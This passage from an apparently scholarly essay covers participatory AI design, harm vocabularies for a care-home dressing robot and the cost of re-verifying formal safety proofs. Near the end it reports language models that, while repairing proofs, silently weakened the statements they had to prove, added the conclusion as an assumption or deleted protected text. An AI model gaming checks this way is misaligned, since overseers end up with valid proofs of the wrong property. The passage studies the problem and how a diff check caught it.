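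When changes are this easy to make, it is harder to claim that a resident's concept is too awkward to include, but she still may not be allowed to make the change. Residents could have a right to see the mappings that affect them, explained in ordinary language with examples, and to reject any that misstate what they mean. This would be more practical than asking them to design a logic, though checking mappings also takes time.

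### Vocabularies that deny other people's standing

Some vocabularies determine whose objections count. Officials under apartheid had their own way of classifying people, and no pluralist should want a system to give it equal weight. A milder case could arise in any care home if an association of relatives defined the agreement of a resident with dementia as whatever her family decides. Under that definition, a robot that holds the resident has her agreement if her daughter has said yes, however hard the resident pulls away.

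If the robot must avoid anything included in any of the vocabularies, the resident's objection protects her. If it must avoid only what all of them include, her objection doesn't protect her, because the relatives' definition leaves it out. If the home decides, the result depends on whether residents or relatives run it.

Ludwig's idea of self-determination suggests a limit, since a group's right to describe its own world doesn't obviously include a right to describe other people in ways that silence them. Designers could let each group's terms govern how the robot treats that group's members, but bar any group from deleting someone else's complaint from the record. This rule isn't neutral, because it overrides a community that believes its elders should speak for everyone. Pluralists have to accept at least that much common ground if they want to protect people from other people's vocabularies.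 They would also have to decide who belongs to which group, and give residents who disagree with their own group a way to opt out of its vocabulary.

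## The case that participation leaves power where it was

Residents can attend a workshop, fill in an "other" box or win the right to opt out of a vocabulary, but they still depend on somebody else to act on their input or honour that right. Sceptics argue that the people in charge of a system usually listen politely and then do much what they would have done anyway. Some think participation can make things worse, because a company that has consulted people is harder to criticise.

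### Unpaid work and public relations

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, separate three activities that all go by the name of participation:

- **Work:** people produce or correct the data that AI systems learn from, often unpaid and without knowing it. Someone who picks out photographs to prove to a website that she is human may be labelling training data.
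- **Consultation:** designers ask people for their views in a short project and make no lasting commitment to them.
- **Justice:** designers and communities work together for years, on terms that benefit both.

They warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language of participation to make an exploitative or empty exercise look respectable. For example, some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but planners can hold the workshop, get the permit and ignore what the residents asked for. The maker of the dressing robot could likewise advertise it as "designed with residents" after one afternoon workshop that changed nothing.

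Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer alternatives and pay people for their work. Paying the residents for the afternoon would be fairer, but it wouldn't give them any more say over the robot.

Their paper argues from examples and doesn't count how often this happens. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed published projects and found that most of them consulted people on details and left the key decisions to others. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026), in *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, go further and conclude that most participatory AI efforts end up performative, but they base this on earlier studies rather than a new count.

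### Who profits from what participants make

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, quote a 1968 French poster that conjugates "participate" as "I participate, you participate", and so on, ending with "they profit". Their oldest example of participation is British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s. Administrators governed through local chiefs, so local people took part in a government that enforced colonial rules on them.

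Birhane and colleagues see a similar risk for Masakhane, a volunteer community that works on translation for African languages. Over 400 people from more than 20 countries took part, voted on meeting agendas and built benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. Few AI projects have given participants as much control. Yet a company with more data and computing power could take the results, sell a translation product and become the authority on those languages. Birhane and colleagues don't say this has happened.

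In 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then kept control of the data by refusing to give it to companies. They had this power because they held something companies wanted. Care-home residents have less to withhold, since a care robot works without their help.

A harm vocabulary that residents helped write could even be used against them. If a resident complains about a harm the vocabulary omits, the manufacturer can answer that her own representatives didn't think it worth including, which it couldn't say if its engineers had written the vocabulary.

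Most of the people who wrote the paper worked at Google or DeepMind, and they want participation to grow. They point out that some benefits of participation, such as confidence and shared knowledge, are gradual and hard to measure. This is a fair reason not to dismiss a project too early, but it also lets a company claim benefits that nobody can check.

*How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) examines a programme in which OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of involving the public in decisions about AI. The results did not bind OpenAI. Moats and Ganguly cite Marci Harris of the civic technology organisation PopVox, who remarked that such exercises are merely "market research" when nothing is at stake. They heard from about half the teams. Most of these were happy with the experience and said that OpenAI hadn't steered them, but many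 also suspected that it wasn't very interested in the results. These impressions don't show what OpenAI did with the reports.

### One model for everyone

Even a company that wanted to share decisions about a general-purpose model would find it hard. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue that such models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape them.

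Two difficulties limit what participation can change. The first is corporate control. Developers answer to shareholders, have little legal liability for what others do with their models, and expose themselves to criticism if they let outsiders in. The second is that people contribute most when they discuss a setting they know, whereas the models are supposed to work everywhere. A teacher can say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but she has much less to go on if a company asks her whether a model should put respect before clear intentions. This second difficulty would remain if a university or a government owned the model.

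A harm vocabulary has the same limit. If a developer asks everyone whom a chatbot might affect, the resulting headings will probably be as broad as AILuminate's, and a specific harm, such as a grip on a resident's arm, will be classified only as "physical harm".

Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation from the general model to two layers above it. The first, the "subfloor", would consist of shared data, rules and audits for one field, such as healthcare, and would be run by non-profits, unions or local governments. The second, the "surface", is a particular tool in a particular place. For software that transcribes medical appointments, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and list the risks to check. Each clinic and its patients would then decide whether they wanted the software at all. Similarly, a federation of residents' groups could maintain a care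 vocabulary that included HoldPerson, and each home could add to it.

These case studies are hypothetical, and the layers would still rest on a model that somebody else controls. In the paper's example from journalism, writers gain influence over developers by asserting their copyright together. For residents, the nearest equivalent may be persuading many homes not to buy the robot.

Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, also think the problem can be solved. They agree that companies centralise development and treat public input as a means to an end, while community projects do neither. But they argue that companies reached their scale by investing in infrastructure, and that comparable investment could extend participation too. This answers the complaint that participation costs too much to spread, but companies would still need a reason to pay for something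 that reduces their control.

### Starting with the people most at risk

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that participation in AI is justified. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) summarises his argument that participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, but is worthwhile where an institution coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or binds them into a cooperative scheme. Himmelreich thinks that AI does none of these things in its own right, and that the institutions using it need democratic control instead.

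Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI in medicine, finance or the courts. Similarly, a resident who has to get dressed can't opt out of using a robot if the home has replaced its morning staff with robots. But they concede that participation needs legal "teeth", outside audits and perhaps different ownership, and that real control would include the power to refuse a system altogether.

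Meg Young, who co-wrote both papers on scale, makes a more practical case in *Participatory AI?* (2025). She recommends starting with the people a system is most likely to harm. They don't represent everyone, but they can name specific changes that also protect others. Random samples of the public are more representative but may dilute these people's concerns. If one adult in 200 lived in a care home, a random panel of 1,000 would include about five residents, and the other 995 could easily outvote them.

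Moats and Ganguly asked teachers in Kolkata to agree on a prompt for ChatGPT, and the teachers chose to have it write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints that the examples were too Western, but the teachers didn't mind that. One teacher worried that pupils would learn to predict the questions if schools across the country used the same tool. A single informal focus group proves little, but the researchers had not thought of this harm, and a survey about cultural bias would have missed it.

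Young's advice is a good way to find missing terms. It also weakens the argument from scale, because a company can learn something useful without consulting the whole world. But the complaint about power still stands unless the people it consults first can also make some of the decisions.

### Ontological flattening

Mushkani locates the loss of power in the categories themselves. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, a diagnosis of ontological flattening requires four conditions:

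1. The meaning of a concept is contested, or depends on its setting or history.
2. An AI system fixes the concept as a restricted category, measure, benchmark target or rule for combining judgements.
3. Disagreement, uncertainty, abstention or context disappears, or counts as noise.
4. The people affected have no meaningful way to contest or revise the choice.

Suppose engineers decide that a nod makes personAgreed true, but residents disagree about whether a nod means agreement. The first two conditions then hold. If the specification records who objected and why, and residents can have the definition changed, the other two conditions fail and the symbol is an ordinary simplification. The same symbol with the same fixed semantics can therefore flatten residents' views in one home and not in another. This answers the objection that every ontology simplifies.

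One of Mushkani's examples is a model that rates how inclusive streets are. Twelve people scored 60 places on 20 streets, and the trained model then scored around 45,000 street images. Participants had linked inclusivity to acceptance and belonging, among other things, but a model whose only input is images may give high scores to streets that look pleasant. In another project, 12 people labelled 100 urban scenes on 30 dimensions. On some dimensions they agreed less than expected by chance, so the majority label on those dimensions is a poor standard for judging a model.

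Mushkani also distinguishes outcome pluralism, where a system's outputs reflect several views, from procedural pluralism, where affected people have authority over its categories, evidence and revision. A robot that lets each resident choose brisk or gentle dressing has some outcome pluralism, but it has no procedural pluralism if only the manufacturer can add an event to its signature.

The proposed audit, Pluralistic Lifecycle Governance, looks at five things:

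- whether people can contest the categories;
- which kinds of knowledge count as evidence;
- whether participants have decision rights;
- whether evaluations report disagreement and abstention;
- who remains responsible after release.

Auditors mark each item as documented, partially documented, absent or unknown, and cite their evidence. They have to distinguish disclosure from authority, because a published list of categories doesn't show that anyone outside the company could change it. Similarly, a workshop is evidence only that people spoke, unless its conclusions had consequences.

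The evidence behind the audit is thin, as Mushkani acknowledges. It consists of existing literature, 11 expert interviews reported only in aggregate, and three of Mushkani's own projects on cities, including the Montreal image generator. Nobody has shown that two auditors would reach the same verdict, or that an audit improves anything. The four conditions are still useful as a definition, but they don't show how common flattening is.

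### Reasoned agreement or room to object

Critics who agree that participants need more power still disagree about how participants should use it. One tradition seeks agreement through discussion. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas wanted the "unforced force of the better argument" to prevail over coercion and bargaining power, as *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) recounts. Researchers have built AI mediators in this spirit, such as the Habermas Machine, which drafts a group statement from participants' opinions, predicts how many will endorse it, and revises it after criticism. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

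The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000) that no rational consensus can include everyone. She sees conflict as permanent and thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to keep fighting for their views. But she also says, in Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, that democracy needs some shared allegiance to basic values and institutions.

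Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, explain how agreement can hide exclusion. A company chooses who attends and what they discuss, and may leave out whatever threatens its business. Participants can then reach a sincere consensus without discussing the most important question. They list three conditions for effective objection from outside: people can organise, power is divided, and people have independent information. For the dressing robot, this might mean a residents' association, a regulator that hears complaints, and observers who don't rely on the robot's log, since the log has no entry for Tuesday's grip.

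The two sides disagree less than they appear to. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes that AI systems keep conflicts between values visible, which good deliberation could also do.

A robot needs some definition of agreement every morning, so residents have to decide on one, and discussion is a reasonable way to do that. After the decision, the right to object matters more, because the people who discover a missing harm may not have taken part in the discussion. But objecting takes energy and organisation. The manufacturer has enough of both to challenge HoldPerson every year, and a resident with dementia may be unable to defend it.

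### Arnstein's ladder and the Democracy Levels

To settle whether power has moved, critics need some way to detect it. Many of them use a scale that Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, devised for city planning in the United States. It has eight rungs:

- **Non-participation:** manipulation and therapy.
- **Tokenism:** informing, consultation and placation.
- **Citizen power:** partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

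On Arnstein's ladder of participation, which she called a simplification, the important step is from placation to partnership. Under placation, participants may advise, but the powerful keep the right to decide. Under partnership, participants can negotiate with the powerful. Under delegated power or citizen control, participants hold most of the seats or manage the programme themselves. One resident on a manufacturer's nine-member ontology board would probably be at placation, even if the other eight members listened sympathetically.

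Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale designed for AI, the Democracy Levels. It tracks how much authority over one kind of decision has passed from an organisation to a democratic process. Their example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI, but the levels fit the dressing robot too:

| Level | How HoldPerson might get into the specification |
|---|---|
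| L0 | The manufacturer decides alone. |
| L1 | Residents recommend it, and the manufacturer interprets the recommendation as it likes. |
| L2 | Residents write the definition, which takes effect unless the manufacturer amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance. |
| L3 | The residents' decision is binding if it is feasible and within their remit. |
| L4 | A binding process also starts automatically in agreed circumstances, such as before each new model of robot. |
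| L5 | Residents' institutions also decide when and how such processes take place, subject to checks and balances. |

A higher level isn't always better, because an organisation could bind itself to a badly made decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and informed, among other things. The feasibility exception at L3 still gives the manufacturer a veto in practice if it alone judges whether its sensors can detect agreement.

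### Five questions about a vocabulary

Both scales measure authority over decisions in general. The following five questions, which are set here and come from neither source, adapt them to harm vocabularies and add a check on results:

1. **Who could propose a term?** People who may only vote on the manufacturer's list can't add what it left out.
2. **Who decided whether to adopt the term, and what it means?** This includes whoever settles disputed cases, a power that the disabled contributors to *DisaBench* didn't have.
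3. **Was the decision binding?** A contract or law that sets a penalty is good evidence. A promise to take views into account is not.
4. **Could people reopen it?** They need to know who may ask, how soon, and who has to answer.
5. **Did the system's behaviour or people's treatment change?** Ideally, observers would count unasked grips before and after the change, and compare them with a home that made no change.

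Residents' formal authority over a robot's specification can change independently of how the robot treats them. Suppose that in one home any resident may propose a term, an elected council adopts HoldPerson, the purchase contract makes the decision binding, and the council can revisit it every year. If nobody enforces the contract, the robot may go on gripping people as before. In another home, a manager receives one letter of complaint and has the robot reprogrammed the next day. The residents are better off, but they have gained no power, because the next manager can reverse the change without asking them.

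## Can a proof survive a change of vocabulary?

Suppose a care home's residents' council adopts the term HoldPerson, and the purchase contract makes the council's decision binding. The manufacturer's engineers could still object that adding a new term would void a safety certificate that took them months to earn. Whether they are right depends on what the new term changes.

### What a proof establishes

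A proof about the dressing robot has four ingredients: the robot's controller π, the world model m, a formula φ such as the ten-minute rule, and a reading I, which fixes what each symbol in the formula means. The controller and the model together determine a set of possible runs. A run is the complete history of one morning, as the model describes it. The reading turns each run into a trace, for example by settling the moment at which DressingStarted occurs. The proof then establishes that:

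for every run r that π can produce in m, the trace I(r) satisfies φ.

The proof doesn't establish that the model resembles the care home, or that the formula covers what patients object to. Dalrymple and colleagues do require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. But the vocabulary also determines what counts as relevant. If the specification has no term for gripping a patient without asking, a model that leaves this out still meets the requirement.

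Renaming a symbol does not invalidate a proof, though other changes to the vocabulary need more care. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) uses a lemma that a renamed SLEEC rule holds of a trace if and only if the original rule holds of the same trace translated back into the old names. If the home renames curtainsOpen to "blindsUp", every proof still holds.

### A term defined from existing terms

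The home might want a name for mornings when the robot starts dressing someone in view of the street. Engineers can define ExposedStart as a DressingStarted that occurs while curtainsOpen is true. All the old proofs remain valid after this addition. It is also a conservative extension, meaning that the enlarged theory proves nothing new in the old symbols. This can be checked by taking any proof that uses ExposedStart and replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs.

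The new word is still useful because the home can count cases of ExposedStart in last year's logs, where the robot already recorded both parts of the definition. A rule against ExposedStart would need its own proof, which might well fail for the current robot because its rules don't forbid starting with the curtains open.

But no definition of this kind can help the patient the robot gripped on Tuesday. The trace was the same on Monday and Tuesday, so any term built from the old symbols must apply to both mornings or to neither.

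### A new basic term

To distinguish the two mornings, engineers have to add something the old symbols can't express. They might add the events ReachForPerson and HoldPerson and a measure, askedFirst, which is true if the robot has asked the patient's permission in the last 30 seconds. The new rule would be `when ReachForPerson then not HoldPerson within 1 minute unless askedFirst`.

The world model now has to track questions and grips. The old proofs still hold if the controller is the same and every run of the new model, with the new details removed, is a run that the old model allowed. This is because the old proofs covered all of those runs, and the old symbols have kept their meanings. The condition can fail if the new details affect the old ones. For example, patients who have just heard a question might hold their arms differently, which could slow the robot in ways that the old model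 ruled out.

Engineers must also resist adding convenient assumptions. If they add the axiom that dressing always starts within five minutes of a question, they can prove new things about DressingStarted, but only because of that axiom.

Even when the old proofs stand, the new rule needs a sensor or software to detect each new term, and a proof that the robot obeys the rule. If the robot already asks every time, engineers can look for that proof without changing the controller. But the council wanted the rule because the robot doesn't ask, so the engineers will probably have to retrain the controller. A retrained controller can produce different runs, so they then have to redo every old proof, and some may fail. Suppose the old controller always started dressing within eight minutes, and the new one asks and then waits up to three minutes for an answer. It may now start after eleven minutes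 and break the ten-minute rule.

The engineers' objection is therefore partly right. They will lose their certificate because the council's decision requires the robot to behave differently, not because the robot's vocabulary has grown. They would also lose it if they retrained the robot to save electricity.

### A new meaning for an old term

Suppose the home changes the meaning of DressingStarted from "the robot has picked up the shirt" to "one sleeve is on", because patients prefer the second definition. Suppose also that the robot picks up the shirt within eight minutes but may take twelve to get the first sleeve on. The ten-minute rule was true under the old meaning and is false under the new one, although neither the robot nor the wording of the rule has changed.

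Every proof that uses DressingStarted, directly or through ExposedStart, now has to be checked again. A proof that the gripper never exceeds a certain force doesn't use the term, so it is still valid. Because the old certificate reads the same after the change, it is safer to keep DressingStarted as it was and add FirstSleeveOn as a new symbol, just as a changed concept in a taxonomy gets a new identifier.

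Some reopened proofs still hold under the new definition. Suppose engineers proved the rule about asking first with HoldPerson read widely enough to include any contact. If the home later decides that only closing the gripper counts, the proof still holds, because every grip is also a contact. Exceptions work the other way round, so the cautious choice for askedFirst is a narrow reading. Engineers who expect an argument about definitions can prove the rule for the widest plausible reading of the harm and the narrowest plausible reading of the exception. The drawback is a more cautious robot, which might be slow to steady a falling patient.

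### Adding a harm to a probability bound

Guarantees about the physical world will often be probabilistic. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of any listed harm during one dressing is at most 0.001 (an invented figure). If the list omits gripping a patient without asking, a robot that did this at every dressing could still meet the bound.

Engineers then add unasked grips to the list and prove a separate bound of 0.004 for them. Let A be the event that one of the old harms occurs and B the event that the robot grips someone without asking. Then:

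P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B) ≤ 0.001 + 0.004 = 0.005

The combined bound of 0.005 holds however the two events are related. If both chances are at their limits and the events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999 × 0.996, or 0.004996. If the old harms occur only when the robot also grips someone without asking, it is 0.004. But both bounds must apply to the same controller, world model and period. If engineers retrain the robot to bring the second figure down to 0.004, they can't add it to the 0.001 they proved for the old controller.

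Small bounds can permit a lot of harm. A home that dresses 40 residents every day does so 14,600 times a year, so a bound of 0.004 per dressing allows an average of up to 58 unasked grips a year.

Adding up the risks also gives manufacturers a reason to keep the list of harms short. If a regulator accepts a total risk of 0.002, the robot passes with the old list and fails with the new one, although it is no more dangerous than before. Regulators could set a separate limit for each harm, so that adding a new one doesn't change the results for the others, and require every certificate to state which version of the list it is based on.

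### Whether any definition can last

All of this assumes that people can settle what a term means and leave it alone for a while. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed statement of human values will stay adequate as AI systems become more capable and autonomous. The argument combines three problems from philosophy:

- Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose.
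- Values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure, so nobody can rank them consistently on one scale.
- A widely used AI system changes the world that its specification was written for.

Spizzirri thinks the known remedies undermine one another. For instance, designers can avoid ranking values by giving a system several objectives, but the meaning of those objectives may change as the system operates.

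The last of the three problems bears most directly on proofs. In one of Spizzirri's examples, designers train an assistant to get users' consent, by which they mean explicit approval. Users grow attached to the assistant and approve things they would once have refused. "Consent" could now mean either explicit approval or a choice free of manipulation, and the specification doesn't distinguish the two because nobody had needed to. Similarly, a dressing robot trained to keep to a schedule might learn that patients say yes most readily when they are half asleep, and ask them then. The measure personAgreed would be true and every proof would remain valid, but the patients' agreement would mean less than it did when the engineers chose the symbol.

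This is a real difficulty because no proof fails, so nothing alerts the engineers. Yet Spizzirri's conclusion leaves more room for verification than the paper's title suggests. The trap is closing a specification, which means no longer revising it in response to what it governs. Spizzirri does not object to specifications in general, and accepts that closed ones are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor from outside. The dressing robot is fairly close to that description.

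The argument is also directed at attempts to capture human values as a whole. A rule against gripping people unasked is narrower and does not require ranking liberty against mercy, although some of the difficulty returns when two rules conflict, as they did for the home robot that faced a fall and a fire. Spizzirri would prefer AI systems that develop their values through continuing interaction with people, but admits that nobody knows whether this can be done. It is hard to see what a verifier would check such a system against.

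How long a definition lasts may depend on why the term is vague. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, compare three philosophical accounts of vagueness, using the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. We can ask the same thing about when a touch becomes a hold:

- **Epistemicism:** there is an exact point, but people don't know where it is. More information should bring the definition closer to it, so revisions would become rarer and proofs would last longer.
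- **Semantic indeterminism:** the point is wherever a community agrees to put it. A proof is useful for as long as the agreement lasts, and only within that community.
- **Ontic incomparabilism:** the world gives no objective reason to prefer one boundary to another, and no set of descriptions can exhaust it. A list of harms would never be final, and people might reasonably refuse the system altogether.

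Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics alone can't resolve the vagueness of "safety", and that AI researchers tend to adopt one of these accounts without noticing. They want developers to provide channels for dissent, meaning objections to the basis on which people agreed to a specification. Engineers can accept this advice without settling the philosophy, because only epistemicism offers any hope of a finished list, and even an epistemicist couldn't tell when the list was finished.

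Other disputes arise because a word has several meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vague terms, which have one meaning with an unclear boundary, from ambiguous ones. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Engineers can resolve ambiguity by adding a symbol for each meaning, which leaves the old symbols unchanged. To resolve vagueness, they have to set a boundary, and if they move it later, they change the meaning of a term that existing proofs use.

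An earlier version of the paper on hard choices, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), describes a dispute that was partly about ambiguity. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. It reported false matches, 40% of which involved people of colour, and concluded that the service was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for such a task. Amazon considered the service safe if it worked as agreed with the customers who configured it, while the ACLU considered it safe only if it protected vulnerable people from harm. So Amazon could have proved its own claim without answering the ACLU's.

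### Versions, exceptions and monitors

The usual reply to the charge of rigidity is to fix meanings within a version and reopen them between versions, so that each proof applies to a specific version. Programmers already work this way. On the developers' mailing list of seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose code has a complete correctness proof, one contributor explains that the team often tries new features without verifying them. Promising features go onto an experimental branch, where some have waited "for a while". A term proposed by a patient could wait there too, so the longer the interval between versions, the weaker this reply becomes.

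Rules with exceptions allow smaller revisions. Suppose that, after some near misses, the home adds `unless personFalling` to the rule about asking first. Any robot that obeyed the stricter rule also obeys the new one, so the old proof is enough. If the exception also adds a duty, such as steadying the patient, engineers need a new proof. Exceptions are a good way to handle cases nobody foresaw, but they avoid the need for a new proof only when they remove duties without adding any.

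A third option is to check the robot while it works. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built a separate program, the enforcer, for a care robot in a rehabilitation centre. The enforcer reads the robot's sensors, works out which of nine SLEEC rules apply, and commands the robot to do what they require. Experts can add or remove rules and upload the new set while the robot is running. In 750 test cases with simulated sensor readings, the enforcer always chose the action the rules called for, taking 76 milliseconds on average.

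Such a monitor could reduce the work of retraining. If engineers prove that the monitor always stops the gripper from closing on a person whom the robot hasn't asked, they can retrain the main controller without redoing the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on how the controller works. This works for prohibitions, which a monitor can enforce by blocking an action, but not for a duty to start dressing within ten minutes.

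A monitor also needs a sensor for every term. Experts could upload a new rule about curtains in an afternoon, but a rule containing askedFirst would have no effect until somebody built a way to detect it. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that where the rules are incomplete, the robot may behave unacceptably and the enforcer can't correct it. Their tests also don't amount to a proof. Calinescu and colleagues list keeping formal guarantees while norms change during operation as an open problem.

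### What re-verification costs

Until recently, the best argument against frequent revision was its price. According to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), verifying seL4 took about 12 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, at an estimated $350 a line. The seL4 team also recorded what it cost to update the proof when they changed the kernel:

| Change | Size of the change | Cost of updating the proof |
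|---|---|---|
| A new call that runs a short sequence of existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months to design and write | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use access rights that broke existing assumptions | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

These changes were to a program rather than a harm vocabulary, but they follow a similar pattern. Combining existing parts took little effort, adding new ones took a lot, and changing the rules for an existing part took far more than its size would suggest.

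AI has very quickly changed how much work it takes to write and repair proofs. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had failed to prove a sample theorem from seL4. By the autumn, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had verified xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The two researchers designed the overall plan and much of the structure, and AI agents wrote the proofs, which a proof checker accepted. Every change to the kernel's source code altered the compiled program that the proofs describe, and each time an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human specialists would have wanted to do this after every change.

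The two projects proved different properties and made different changes, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the agents' updates took hours, while the seL4 team's took person-weeks or person-years.

Many broken proofs need little repair. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring* (2026) examined proofs that broke when programmers reorganised a program. Changing a single identifier repaired 109 of the 139 failures that suited a simple fix.

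A longer list of harms could still require much longer proofs. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, cites an analysis of seL4 which found that proof length grows with the square of the size of the property. If that held for harm rules, doubling the size of a property would make its proof four times as long, while adding a second property of the original size would only double the total proof length. Engineers would therefore do better to write a separate rule for each harm than one long definition of "safe".

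ARIA hopes to reduce the work further with a new kind of database for proofs. In Ammann's design, the database stores programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text files, and keeps every version. It can reject changes that come without a proof. It checks incrementally, so it doesn't have to recheck everything when facts are added. Engineers could add askedFirst on a separate branch, and when they merged it, the database would identify any constraint the change violated. If they redefined DressingStarted, the database could in principle find the proofs that depend on the term and recheck only those.

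This was still a design goal in May 2026, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Such a database can only track what people put into it. If a technician recalibrates the camera that detects DressingStarted, the symbol's meaning changes in practice, but the database doesn't show it. Ammann lists a related problem as unsolved, which is how to give a regulator who receives a proof good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

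Even when proofs are easy to redo, adding a new term for the dressing robot takes other work. Most of that work is now likely to go into the sensor, the world model and the argument over what the term should mean. A kernel runs on a processor whose designers have published an exact description of it, but nobody has an exact description of a stiff shoulder or a wet sleeve. A manufacturer can fairly cite these difficulties when it resists a new term, but the effort of redoing the proofs is becoming a poor excuse.

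### Who can reopen a specification

Once revision takes days instead of years, it matters more who may request it. De Sanctis and colleagues describe a system in which experts write and refine the rules. Stakeholders may revisit the rules at any stage, but there is no stated procedure for a patient to initiate this. The four reviewers of the rules were academics who had published on SLEEC. They did improve the rules. For example, if a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, they had the robot ask the patient what to do. We do not know whether patients would have raised other matters. Ammann wants institutions that let people contest specifications, but also does not specify who would have that right.

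A home could write such a right into its contract. A complaint from one patient, supported by a witness, might require the manufacturer to draft a term, attempt a proof and publish the result within a month. That demand would have been absurd when an update could take a person-year, but it is less so now, at least for terms that existing sensors can detect.

Patients also need protection while they wait for the new version. If the council adopts askedFirst in March and the new version arrives in September, the old certificate remains valid for six months and the robot keeps gripping people. The home could stop using the robot, have staff stand beside it, or impose a crude temporary rule based on its existing sensors, such as a ban on closing the gripper within reach of a person. Such a ban would forbid far more than the council wants, and staff would have to help patients with their sleeves.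 If the manufacturer had to pay for that staff time, it would have a reason to finish the new version quickly.

### How revision can weaken protection

Easy revision also helps anyone who wants a weaker rule. A proof of a strict rule also proves every weaker rule that follows from it, so weakening a rule needs no new proof, while tightening it needs a new proof and perhaps a new sensor. A manufacturer might find personAgreed hard to detect and propose askedFirst instead. The rule would look much the same, but the robot could then ask, be told "no" and take the patient's arm anyway.

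AI agents sometimes weaken statements unasked. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, found that a language model silently changed the statements it was supposed to prove in order to make them easier. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) warns that a weakened theorem or an inappropriate new precondition can produce a valid proof of the wrong property. The proof checker can't catch this because it only checks whether the proof fits the statement.

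Woodcock and colleagues measured how often this happens. They asked a model to repair broken proofs in Isabelle, a proof checker, and marked which text it was allowed to edit. Isabelle accepted 144 of the repaired files, but the model had changed protected text in six of them. It had added the conclusion as an assumption in one file and deleted material around the proof in the other five.

A separate program that compared the files before and after caught all six forbidden changes. When the model could submit only the body of the proof, it made no forbidden changes and produced 29 valid repairs in 36 attempts, compared with 31 when it could edit the whole file. That is a small loss, and anyone who uses AI to maintain safety proofs should probably accept it and restrict the model this way. The test covered only twelve proofs, all from the researchers' own projects.

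These safeguards don't restrain a manufacturer that has the authority to edit the specification. To guard against such edits, the home needs a way to recognise when a rule has been weakened. If only the rule has changed, software can often check whether the new version implies the old one. If it doesn't, some protection may have been lost.

Changed definitions are harder to compare, but the home could apply the old and new definitions to recordings of the same mornings. If the old one gives a count of 300 unasked grips and the new one gives 12, somebody should have to explain the difference. The contract could let stricter terms take effect as soon as engineers have proved them, and require the residents' council to approve any change that fails either test. But the comparison needs film or raw sensor data, because the log keeps only the values the old definition produced. Residents may not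 want the home to store film of them getting dressed.

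## Who decided the terms: evidence from AI projects and standards

A contract that let residents block a weaker definition of an unasked grip would give them more authority over an AI system's terms than people outside the development team usually have. Estimates of how rare such authority is depend on which projects a researcher counts. The evidence comes from reviews of practice, from exercises in which developers asked the public for rules, and from the drafting of European codes and standards. For each case, we can ask the five questions set out earlier: who could propose a term, who decided on it, whether the decision was binding, whether people could reopen it, and what changed afterwards.

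### Reviews of practice

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Fernando Delgado and three colleagues read 80 papers on AI projects that had used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Participants could influence the user interface in all 80 projects. Only eight projects involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them comment on how the model worked, such as which features it used. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Most projects that asked people for their preferences or values did so only once, and one interviewee said that "participatory" often meant two hours.

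None of the projects let participants rule out AI. Little follows from this, because a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have produced a paper about designing an AI system. The reviewers didn't record whether participants could add a category to a list. The closest cases are the eight projects that opened their scope and purpose to participants, but a team could do that and still keep its own list of harms.

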